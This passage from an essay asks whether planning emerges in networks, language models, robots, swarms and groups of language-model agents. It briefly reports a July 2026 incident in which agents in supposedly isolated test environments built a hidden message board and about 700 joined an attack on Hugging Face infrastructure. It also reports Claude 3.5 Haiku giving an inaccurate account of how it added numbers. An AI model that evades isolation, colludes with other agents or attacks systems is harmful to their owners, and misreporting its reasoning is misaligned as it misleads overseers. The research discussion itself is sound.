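3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This travels back along the route and erases it, so that another route can take over.
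4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 route channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 percent. When they strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on the small grids.

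The second step in the list involves prediction, because the connections encode where a box ends up after each push. The network has therefore learned part of a predictive world model, which it uses to construct and reject routes before acting. This is planning by any reasonable standard, though the network compares routes crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of each route's length. Short routes tend to be chosen because their two ends meet first.

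The result shows that a system can plan without anyone building in a model and a planner, but it is less clear how widely this applies. The DRC design stores its numbers in a grid that matches the board, which gave the network a ready-made structure for a map. The network also receives the entire board as input, and the rules never change. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a general design would learn to plan in any environment.

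### Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and that text can contain an explicit plan. It is harder to tell whether a model also plans without writing anything down, or only reacts to the text so far.

The best-known evidence comes from a rhyme written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that internal activity associated with "rabbit" was present before the model began the second line. Anthropic had guessed that the model was writing word by word without much forethought. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language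 Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the activity associated with "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, and the rest of the line changed to suit the new word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this into a general test with two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the later word. In the paper's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it doesn't need this representation to write "is", so there is no backward planning.

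Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. A model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", and it can choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it anticipates the next word. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Some of the middle-sized models had the necessary knowledge but failed because they did not plan ahead. On a similar task, they could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

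Hanna and Ameisen then removed the internal activity for "accountant", and the models became less likely to write "an". When they amplified such activity in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better. Removing such activity barely affected cases that called for "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

On rhyming couplets, the same models planned much less. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen could switch it to a different rhyme about 40 percent of the time by altering its activity at the end of the first line, which shows forward planning. They then tested for backward planning by removing the last word of each altered line, and found that the remaining words suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. In most cases the model seems to store the required sound, write most of the line without regard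 to it, and retrieve it near the end.

*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the disagreement may come from how each study measures backward planning, but researchers agree that finding information about a future word inside a network isn't enough to show planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), for example, distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where changing the activity changes that rhyme. Asking the model is not a reliable test either. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the total and partly by using a memorized fact about the last digits, but when researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one.

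These models contain stored goals that affect what they write, and they sometimes prepare for those goals over a few words or a line, which is a limited kind of planning. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude 3.5 Haiku used "habit" instead, so it had an alternative available. But nobody has shown that it compared two complete lines by their predicted results, as the Sokoban network compares routes. The strongest models of late 2026 may well plan further ahead, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size even among small models.

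### Robot controllers with and without prediction

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the can in the mug" and directly produces movements. It is far larger than anything Brooks built, but it has the same basic form as a reactive controller, because no part of it is designed to predict what a movement will do.

A controller of this type may still learn something about how a scene changes. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA, a well-known example, and could partly read from its internal activity how the scene was about to change. They concluded that it contains an internal world model. That is plausible, but a probe can find information that a network never uses, so the result establishes an implicit model at most.

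The main alternative is a world-action model, which starts from a network trained to generate video and learns to predict both what the camera will show and how the robot should move. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such controllers coped better than direct ones when the researchers disturbed the test conditions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* introduced DreamZero, a world-action model that generalized to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as the best direct controllers in tests on real robots. DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of varied robot data, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

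Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of prediction, since the two kinds of controller also differ in their training data and starting networks. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four versions of one controller on more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks.

| Predicts video in training | Predicts video while acting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 91.8% |
| Yes | Yes, together with the movements | 90.6% |
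| Yes | Yes, before choosing the movements | 91.3% |
| No | No | 83.8% |

Training the controller to predict improved its performance by eight percentage points, but having it predict while acting added nothing. The version that didn't predict while acting also responded more than four times as fast as existing controllers that predict before they act. This seems to support reactive control, because the finished controller acts without predicting the future, although its training gave it information about how scenes change.

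Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, showed that the conclusion depends on how familiar the task is. They trained pairs of controllers with the same video network. In each pair, one controller acted from the current view alone, like the fastest version in the previous study, and the other first generated a picture of the future and then chose movements to match it.

| Test | Current view only | With a predicted future |
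|---|---|---|
| Familiar simulated tasks | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| The same tasks with altered objects, positions or instructions | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| New tasks in a different simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

On the real robot, the controller without prediction often handled the wrong object, or abandoned the right one after failing to grasp it. It got at least one block into a bowl in 80 percent of trials but never all three. The other controller placed all three in 85 percent of trials.

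The very large gap in the last two rows should be treated with caution because there were only 20 trials per task. The gap in the second row is also just three points, so prediction doesn't always matter this much outside the training data. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) concludes that the best design depends on the length of the task, how much the scene differs from training, and the number of demonstrations. Still, the pattern fits the theorem on general agents, in which a model becomes necessary as the range of goals grows.

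The prediction doesn't have to be detailed. A video generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Kapoor and colleagues trained a third controller that runs only one of these steps and chooses its movements from the network's internal activity at that point, without completing the picture. In simulation, it succeeded almost as often as a controller using full prediction, with about a sixth of the delay. They argue that a controller mainly needs enough information to distinguish one possible future from the others.

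All these controllers predict, but they do not plan in the full sense, because they generate one future and follow it rather than comparing several. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a system that compares several. A direct controller proposed eight movements, a learned model predicted the result of each, and the system carried out the one whose predicted result was closest to the next subgoal. This raised success on 16 tasks from 65 to 77 percent. With an untrained model in place of the learned one, the system did worse than the direct controller alone, so the improvement came from the learned model's predictions.

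This kind of planning nearly doubled the success rate on new variants of familiar objects, from 25 to 49 percent. On entirely new objects or movements, both the direct controller and the combined system had success rates near zero. The model could choose the best of the direct controller's eight proposals, but that didn't help when none of them was useful.

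## Whether reactive components gain planning capacities when combined

The robot system that chose among eight proposed movements could plan, but neither its direct controller nor its learned model could plan alone. A system can therefore plan even when none of its parts can. It is less clear whether this can happen when none of the parts predicts anything, as in Brooks's robots, or when people connect many programs without intending the result to plan.

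### What combination adds

Combining rules that have no memory usually produces another rule with no memory. Suppose one rule, f, turns a sonar reading x into a heading, and a second, g, turns the heading into wheel speeds. Together they compute g(f(x)), which depends only on the current reading. Even a thousand such rules would respond in the same way whenever the reading was the same, so they would retain no record of whether a lamp had flashed on the left or right side of a corridor. The exception is a circuit in which signals travel in a loop, because a loop can store information.

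Finite state machines have memory, and combining them multiplies the number of possible states. Ten machines with eight states each have up to 8¹⁰ joint states, or about 1.07 billion, but this amounts to only 30 bits of memory, three for each machine. The machines may never reach most of these states. If nine of the machines always copy the tenth, only eight joint states occur.

To plan, a system must use what it stores to predict and compare the results of possible actions, so even a very large memory isn't enough. A mechanical counter with ten numbered wheels has ten billion possible states, but it doesn't compare alternatives.

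Simple parts can plan together even if none of them can plan alone. The computer that ran STRIPS for Shakey, for example, consisted of switches, none of which planned. Whether a collection of reactive parts can plan depends on how they are organized, and adding more parts is not enough by itself.

Machines can also store information outside themselves. In a building with 20 doors, a robot that marks each door it has tried can record any of about a million combinations of tried and untried doors without any internal memory. Biologists call coordination through such changes to the surroundings stigmergy, a term the French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites build. Termites first drop mud balls at random, but each ball contains a scent that makes other termites more likely to drop theirs nearby. The mud piles up into columns, and scent drifting between neighboring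 columns makes them lean together until they join into arches.

### Eighty-one pucks

Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, used stigmergy to coordinate robots. They placed 81 pucks, each four centimeters across, in a regular grid in a square arena with sides of 2.5 meters. Between one and five identical robots then drove around, each with a C-shaped gripper at the front that could push pucks. The robots had three behaviors:

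- If no sensor is active, drive straight ahead.
- If the infrared sensors detect a wall or another robot, turn away through a random angle. The gripper keeps any pucks it is pushing.
- If the gripper is pushing three or more pucks, back up for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, and turn through a random angle.

Avoiding obstacles took priority over dropping pucks. The robots had no radio link and no information about their position, and nobody had specified where the pucks should go. Within about ten minutes, most of the pucks were in small clusters. Some clusters then grew quickly while others disappeared, until two or three large ones were left. The robots moved pucks between these for a long time before all 81 were in one pile.

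The gripper's switch responded the same way to a cluster of three pucks as to a cluster of 30, so the robots could not have been choosing the larger ones. Beckers and colleagues attributed the result to the geometry of collisions. A robot removes pucks from a cluster only if it strikes the edge at a shallow angle. If it hits the cluster more directly, the resistance closes the switch and the robot leaves behind any pucks it was carrying.

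Suppose a cluster of nine pucks has a radius of six centimeters. A cluster of 36 then has a radius of about 12, because the radius grows with the square root of the number of pucks. Suppose also that a robot carrying one puck takes another if its path passes within one centimeter of the edge, and adds its own puck if the path goes deeper.

1. On either side of the small cluster's center, paths across five centimeters add a puck and paths across one centimeter remove one.
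2. For the large cluster, the figures are 11 centimeters and one.
3. A robot carrying two pucks adds both wherever it hits. It hits the large cluster twice as often, because the cluster is twice as wide.
4. A robot carrying nothing can only remove pucks. The strip in which it can do so becomes slightly narrower as a cluster grows.

Large clusters therefore gain more pucks than small ones and lose fewer. Since there are only 81 pucks, small clusters shrink as large ones grow. Growth also makes further growth more likely, because a larger cluster is easier to hit directly. In the experiments, once a cluster passed about 25 pucks, it remained the largest until the end.

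One robot could do the whole job because it responded to the results of its own earlier actions. Over three runs with each group size, the average completion time fell as the group grew from one robot to three, then rose with four and five. Three robots took slightly under 126 minutes on average.

Beckers and colleagues attributed the slowdown to encounters between robots. A typical encounter lasted four seconds and occupied two robots, so 100 encounters took more than 13 minutes of robot time. In a 20-minute test, a fourth robot added 20 minutes of working time but also caused just over 100 extra encounters, so the net gain was less than seven minutes. The extra encounters are roughly what one would expect from the number of possible pairs, which rises from three with three robots to six with four and ten with five. Encounters could also undo finished work. Because avoidance had priority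 over dropping, two robots that met beside a cluster could carry parts of it away as they turned.

Three runs per group size are too few to establish that the best number of robots is exactly three. The general pattern is better supported, since Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus also found that groups of robots become less productive beyond a certain size. The decline went along with more interference, and the size at which it began depended on how the robots coordinated.

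Only the experimenters, who stopped the robots every ten minutes to record the clusters, could tell when the task was complete. If they let a run continue after that, the robots knocked a puck or two off the pile, carried them around and brought them back, because nothing else in the arena could make them drop pucks.

The experimenters could still influence where the pile formed. When they put a large saucer in the arena, three robots built the pile around it in 126 minutes. The saucer had only changed where collisions triggered dropping, though an observer might say that the robots had received a new goal. The experimenters also tried adding a plate to compete with the saucer. They stopped that run after 300 minutes, when most of the pucks were under the plate and the saucer was gradually moving toward it.

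The pile of pucks served as a shared memory outside the robots. If someone had put the pucks back on the grid after an hour, the robots would have lost all their progress. Gauci went further in a doctoral thesis, with robots that gathered into a group without any memory or arithmetic. Each robot's only sensor detected whether another robot was in its line of sight. In both cases, simple rules produced an orderly result, but the robots did not form or compare possible courses of action.

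### How ants choose a path, and when they choose badly

Ant colonies come closer to comparing alternatives when they form trails. Beckers and colleagues describe how ants of some species lay a chemical called a pheromone as they walk between the nest and food. Other ants' likelihood of following a trail rises more than in proportion to the trail's strength. The pheromone also evaporates, so a trail fades if few ants use it. One trail eventually dominates, and it is "usually" the best in length and in the richness of the food it leads to.

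A simple model shows why ants usually, but not always, settle on the best path. In the model, two paths lead to the same food, and one is half as long as the other. Each ant chooses a path, walks back and forth along it for an hour, and then chooses again. An ant on the short path makes twice as many trips, so it leaves twice as much pheromone at each point. The chance that an ant chooses a path is proportional to the square of the pheromone concentration on it.

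If the short trail has x times as much pheromone as the long one, it attracts x² times as many ants and receives 2x² times as much new pheromone. Evaporation removes the same fraction from both trails. The short trail's share of the pheromone therefore grows only if 2x² is greater than x, so x must be greater than one half.

Now suppose six ants set out before there is any trail, and each picks a path at random. If two take the short path and four take the long one, the trails are equally strong after an hour, and the colony then tends to settle on the short path. If only one ant takes the short path, its trail is 40 percent as strong as the other, and the colony tends to settle on the long path. The chance that at most one ant takes the short path is about 11 percent.

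A colony can also get stuck on a longer path if a shortcut opens late, because ants disproportionately favor the stronger trail. Even a path ten times shorter than the established one would need a trail a tenth as strong before it began to gain on the old one. If ants chose in proportion to the pheromone, the shorter path would always gain, but the colony would settle much more slowly.

In a sense the colony compares paths, but only by having ants walk them. A planner could reject the longer path after predicting its length, but the ants have to use both paths before one trail can grow stronger than the other.

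### A swarm that finds the right order

Garattoni (2020) argues in *Cognitive Abilities in Swarm Robotics* that reactive robots can plan collectively. The evidence is a swarm that had to do several tasks in an order nobody had programmed into it. In one of Garattoni's examples, a robot has to fetch a crate, fill it with fruit and load it onto a truck. In the laboratory, three booths with colored lights represented the tasks. A robot performed a task by entering a booth, and immediately received a signal indicating whether it had done so in the right order.

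The correct order in one filmed run was red, green, blue. According to Garattoni and Birattari (2020), in *Cognitive abilities in swarm robotics*, which accompanies the thesis, it went as follows:

1. Three of the 20 robots each tried a different booth, then stopped beside it to act as its "guardian". The robot at the red booth had received a positive signal, and the other two had received negative ones.
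2. More robots lined up to form a chain between the guardians. The remaining robots followed the chain from booth to booth.
3. A robot that had done the red task reached the blue booth. The blue guardian had stored only that blue was not first, so it sent the robot in, and the robot failed. From then on, the guardian admitted only robots that had completed two tasks.
4. Another robot did the red task, skipped blue and succeeded at green. It later returned to the blue booth and succeeded there too, about eight and a half minutes into the run.
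5. After about 18 minutes, the robots had completed the correct order ten times.

In nine of ten runs with real robots, the swarm completed ten correct sequences within 40 minutes. In the remaining run, it found the right order but completed only nine sequences.

Garattoni then made the problem harder by withholding the signal until a robot had done all the tasks. In this version, the guardians direct the other robots through every possible order in turn, six for three tasks and 24 for four. Each guardian stores only its own task's position in the current order, so no robot ever has the complete sequence.

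This is the best case for collective planning by reactive robots. The swarm tries alternative sequences, drops those that fail and keeps the one that works. But it tests each sequence by carrying it out, whereas planning in the STRIPS sense means evaluating predicted consequences. I would therefore call it a collective search by trial and error.

Ten tasks can be done in 3,628,800 orders, and the swarm could need almost seven years to try them all at one per minute. A planner could reject five of the six orders in the fruit example before any robot moved if it stored the facts that filling requires a crate and loading requires a full one. Trial and error also works badly if one wrong order does permanent damage, such as crushing the fruit.

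Garattoni also designed the swarm's search method, writing the rules by which the guardians step through the orders and fixing the number of tasks in advance. If one guardian fails, the swarm cannot complete the mission.

### From robot swarms to AI services

A similar question about combination arises for software. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of very advanced AI usually imagine the system as the mind of a rational agent with its own goals. He proposed thinking instead about many services that each do a limited task. Shah's summary of the work includes translation and medical diagnosis as examples.

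Drexler made roughly this argument in a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI services can automate. Those services can then be used to develop further services. A collection that can produce a service for any new task has general abilities, although no single service does. Drexler concluded that "comprehensive" in the name serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

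The argument is persuasive that a set of narrow programs can cover a wide range of work, much as a city can without any one person who can do every job. But this does not show that the set as a whole pursues no goals. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) takes Drexler's ideas seriously but is skeptical of many of his conclusions.

One reason for doubt is that feedback loops, shared records and retries can make a collection of services behave as if it had a goal. Suppose a company connects three services. One writes advertisements, another publishes them, and a third enters the resulting sales in a shared record. The first service bases new advertisements on the entries with the highest sales. If a website stops accepting the advertisements, the sales recorded for that site drop to zero and the first service shifts to other sites. The collection now acts as if it were trying to increase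 sales and could work around obstacles, although each service does only its own job.

Retries add persistence. If a service succeeds on 20 percent of attempts and another program restarts it after each failure, the chance of success within ten independent attempts is 89 percent. The idle timer in Brooks's robot Allen had a similar effect.

So far, the advertising system only searches by trial and error, like the ants and the swarm. Suppose the company adds a service that forecasts the sales from 20 possible multi-step campaigns, and a rule that runs the campaign with the best forecast. The combined system now plans, because it forms sequences of actions, predicts their consequences and acts on the comparison, even if the company never set out to build an agent that plans. Drexler's case therefore shows that general abilities don't require a single planner, but keeping each service narrow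 isn't enough to prevent the collection from planning.

### Software as an environment

Software suits this kind of coordination particularly well. In *Intelligence without Robots*, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni (1993) replied to Brooks's argument that mobile robots should be the foundation of AI research. He argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments in these environments are also cheaper and avoid difficulties of perception and movement that he considered peripheral.

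Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built a "softbot", or software robot. According to *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994), its equivalents of motors included programs for sending mail and for transferring and changing files, and its equivalents of sensors included early internet search tools.

Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model works even better here than in a room. A program that needs to know whether a file exists can check the folder at that moment and get an exact answer rather than a noisy echo. A file also stays where it is until something changes it, and programs on distant computers can read it. A few simple programs that leave files for one another can therefore share a much larger and more dependable memory than the robots had in their pucks.

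But rereading a folder does not show what a command would do to its contents. A program that deletes the only copy of a file or sends a message to the wrong person cannot undo the mistake by looking again. Etzioni reported that work on the softbot had led the group to study planning with incomplete information and ways to alternate planning with action. The software environment supported Brooks's point about stored copies, but prediction was still useful there.

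### Groups of language-model agents

Many current AI systems consist of several agents, each a language model that can use tools. Recent experiments have tested what such groups gain from shared memory. The most careful of these, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a store where they could save notes. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents.

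Two of the agents had halves of one problem. In one example, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298, the second had to add the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither agent received the other's number. A successful run went like this:

1. All four agents check the store and find it empty.
2. The first agent saves its sum, 34, and the second saves 39. The other two agents also save results.
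3. The two agents check the store again, and each finds an entry with the name of the value it lacks.
4. Each reads the other's value, multiplies, and submits 1326.

With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description, got 47 of 50. Abrahamsson and colleagues then gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. The agents still wrote notes, but no run succeeded in either version. This is strong evidence that the shared store made success possible.

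Removing one clause from the instructions had almost as large an effect. The clause told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, agents read one another's entries in only one of 50 runs, compared with all 50 before, and again both versions agreed. This happened because the agents checked the store at the start, when it was empty, and their partners usually wrote their first entries one step later. Of the 100 agents with halves of a problem, 99 looked again after the partner had written when the clause was included, and none did when it was removed. The puck robots had needed no such instruction, because random wandering brought them back to the clusters.

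Other models failed for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in none of the 50 runs in the first version, mostly because its agents rarely saved their results. When the experimenters put the missing values in the store beforehand, it succeeded in 48 of 50, so its agents could already use shared information.

These results concern communication more than planning. A very simple reactive controller with a little memory could do the same task by saving its half, checking the store until the other half appears, multiplying, and submitting. A single agent with both numbers could also solve the problem easily, so the group gained a way to combine information that the experimenters had split up, rather than an ability that its members lacked.

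Even so, an accidental channel can have large effects. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a July 2026 incident. Agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments found traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board within a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

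Private memory can also help agents coordinate. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two agents invented a code using only the history of their earlier attempts. Agents with a lasting private notebook coordinated most reliably (a score of 0.867). Agents that could see only a moving window of recent rounds did worse as the number of possible signals grew, because they had to keep working out the code again. A notebook stores a convention once the agents have found it, but this comparison does not test whether they planned.

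Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure directly whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Each agent picks a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents can easily get stuck. If ten agents have to reach a total of 53 and all choose 5, they get only 50. If all then choose 6, they get 60, and they may go back and forth forever. They can succeed if three choose 6 and seven choose 5, but this requires them to behave differently from one another.

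One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target, and I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A positive S means that the current V gives more information about the future V than the X_k do when their separate contributions are added up. Riedl compared the results with data in which the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses were shuffled.

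Groups with plain instructions showed some of this joint structure but little useful coordination. Giving the agents different personalities made them differ more consistently in behavior. They complemented one another in pursuing the target only when they were also told to think about what others might do.

A positive S is not evidence of planning. Two coins have a related property, because only the two together show whether they match. Riedl also stated that the study was not meant to show that a group does better than one agent. A single agent with the same feedback could find a number from 0 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time.

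### Where the robot analogy breaks

The puck robots are useful evidence about combining reactive components because their controllers were so simple. If a group of them had planned, the planning could only have come from how they interacted with one another and with the pucks. This inference does not hold for language-model agents, because each one has already learned a great deal about how the world works. Language models can also write out a plan, and some can prepare for a later word before they write it. In the arithmetic experiment, one agent noted that it lacked a value and would therefore save the result it had, so a single agent was already connecting a present action with a later need.

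If a group of such agents plans, one member may have made the plan and the others carried it out. Riedl's most successful instruction was for each agent to think about the others, so some of the coordination may have come from individual agents' predictions. The fairest comparison is with a single agent that has the same information, memory and number of model calls as the whole group. If the single agent does equally well, combining the agents has not added a capacity to plan.

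### Three tests

The first test is to block a path. Suppose a group of agents normally delivers a file through one server and has never used a second server that would also work. Before the agents start, an experimenter closes the first server and posts a notice of the closure in the shared record. The group's first action matters most, because almost any system with retries will eventually try something else.

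The second test changes the value of the goal. Suppose the group has learned a long routine that ends in a printed report, and the client now wants only the data behind it. The experimenter changes the description of what the client wants, but not the instructions for the earlier steps. A group that works backward from the outcome should drop the unnecessary steps at once, whereas one that follows a stored routine should keep performing them until poor results accumulate in its record.

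The third test removes the shared memory, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did. It would reveal more if the experimenter removed the memory only after the group had settled on a course of action. In one version, each agent would keep a private copy of everything written so far, and in the other, agents would keep no record. Comparing the two would separate the effect of losing stored facts from the effect of losing contact with the other agents.

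The four views of Brooks's robots lead to different expectations:

| View | Blocked path | Changed goal | Shared memory removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks: sensing can replace a central model | The group tries the usual path and reacts to the block | Behavior changes when the signals that trigger it change | Performance falls where the record served as the group's surroundings, and recovers when it returns |
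| Critics: hidden facts need internal representation | Only a group that represents the closure and the alternative switches before trying | Only a group that represents the outcome drops the early steps at once | The group fails at tasks that depend on the lost facts, unless agents have copies |
| Observer: purposes belong to a description | Either result is possible, and the better description is the one that predicted it | Either result is possible, for the same reason | The result depends on what happens inside, but the observer may count the record as part of the agent |
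| Theorem: general competence requires a model | If the group handles many such changes immediately, its choices reveal where the paths lead | One model supports choices about many different goals | If the record held part of the model, the group can reliably achieve fewer goals |

The observer view is the hardest to test this way, since it is compatible with almost any result. The theorem establishes what must be true of a group that passes often enough, but not whether a particular group will pass. The first two views differ most clearly on the blocked path, provided that the notice does not itself trigger a stored reaction. A program with the rule "if there is a closure notice, use the second server" would pass without predicting anything, so the experimenter would have to vary the closures and goals in ways that no short list of rules could cover.

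Abrahamsson and colleagues ran a version of the third test but not the other two. The strongest evidence that combining reactive components had produced planning would be a group that passed the first two tests on new tasks when a single agent with equal resources failed. The group would also have to lose this advantage when the experimenter cut the connections between its members.
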